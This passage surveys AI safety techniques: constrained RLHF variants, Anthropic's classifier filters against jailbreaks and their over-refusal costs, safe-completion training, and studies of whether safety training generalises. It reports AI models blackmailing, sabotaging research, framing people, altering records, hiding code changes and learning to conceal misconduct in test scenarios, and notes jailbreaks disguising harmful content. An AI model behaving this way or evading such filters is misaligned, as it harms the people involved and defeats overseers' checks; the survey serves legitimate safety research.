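The constraint also limits only the average cost. Suppose the cost model gives a safe answer −1 and a dangerous one +5, and the limit is zero. A model that writes one dangerous answer for every five safe ones meets the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this by penalising violations on each prompt, so that very safe answers on other prompts can't offset them.

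Other variants change different parts of the method. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several of them:

- HC-RLHF requires the model to meet the safety limit with high statistical confidence.
- RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so rare but severe harms can count even if the average is low.
- SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning with simpler supervised learning.

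The paper's method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original approach to models that also process images. Like other Lagrangian methods, they can all discourage only harm that their cost signal detects.

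### Filtering the model's answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters that Anthropic developed to check conversations with its language model, Claude. Both are separate from Claude. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, the company can update the list and retrain the filters without retraining Claude.

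The defense is mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that get a model to answer many different harmful questions. Human testers spent thousands of hours attacking an early version without finding a jailbreak that worked on most of the target questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic tested a later version of the filters on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for each answer by about 24%.

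Even a small increase in refusals can affect many harmless users. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the filters stop 95 of them while wrongly refusing 0.38% of the rest. The filters would refuse about 3,800 harmless requests, so only about one refusal in 41 would be justified.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of only 0.05% on ordinary traffic. In the same example, that would mean about 500 wrongful refusals if they all fell on harmless requests. The new system made three main changes:

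- **Context.** It judges each answer together with the conversation, because someone can get a model to disguise harmful content so that the answer looks harmless on its own.
- **Two stages.** A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to an expensive one.
- **Internal signals.** Small classifiers called probes read the language model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway.

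Together, these changes reduced the system's compute to about 1/40 of what a single large classifier would use to judge every answer in context. Most of such a saving can come from having two stages. If the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 50 and 2% of conversations need both, the average is 2 units instead of 50. But harmful content that the first check misses never reaches the second, so the first check has to be sensitive.

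Some attacks still get through. For future work, the paper suggests using the classifiers' signals while the model generates text, which would make the filter work more like a mask. It also suggests training the language model itself to resist attempts at disguise.

The harm rates for Safe RLHF and Anthropic's filters can't show which approach is better, because the Safe RLHF study used a small model and fixed prompts, while Anthropic tested its filters against deliberate attacks on a much stronger model that already had safety training. Constrained training adds cost before release, whereas a filter adds to the cost of every conversation. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without the filter, but trained-in safety stays in the model unless someone trains it away.

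### From refusals to safe completions

A filter that only blocks answers gives users nothing, even when part of their request is harmless, and models trained to refuse have the same drawback. *ALTSTEER* (2026) cites evidence that the safety gained from refusal training can be shallow, because a model may learn the wording of a refusal without learning which content is harmful. Its method keeps the refusal but adjusts the model's internal activity so that the answer also includes an explanation and safer alternatives.

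OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) changes the training itself, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within its safety rules and penalising unsafe answers in proportion to their severity. The model therefore doesn't have to choose between full compliance and refusal based on what the user seems to want. If someone asks about mixing cleaning products, for example, it can explain which combinations to avoid and what to do after an accident, without giving instructions for producing a dangerous gas.

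Like a Lagrangian method, this training penalizes harm, but it rates how severe the harm in each answer is and doesn't set a limit on average harm. OpenAI compared the approach with refusal training in controlled experiments, and compared GPT-5, which was trained this way, with the older model o3. Safety improved on requests that could have harmless or harmful purposes, the remaining failures were less severe, and the answers were much more helpful. The controlled experiments are the stronger evidence, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

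A simple count of failures would miss the lower severity. A model that gives vague but inappropriate advice in 2% of cases may do less harm than one that gives complete dangerous instructions in 1%. But an answer that omits the most dangerous details can still help someone who combines it with answers to other questions, so designers also need to check whole conversations.

### Whether training for safety carries over

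A model can learn to behave well in the situations it was trained on without becoming safer elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three fictional scenarios in which Claude could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system behaved well reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

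However, training on cases like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because the test then gives less warning of remaining problems. The same concern applies to a filter's log after the agent has trained on the proposals the filter blocked. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can also teach a model to hide them.

Training carried over better when the examples showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the model giving advice, instead of the model making the choice itself. This training matched the best result on the tests with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's principles more closely, the rate of harmful choices was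 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited range of situations and can't rule out harmful behaviour in others.

In later work published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers looked for such behaviour in simulated workplaces. Models had improved greatly on the original blackmail tests, but the researchers found new failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.
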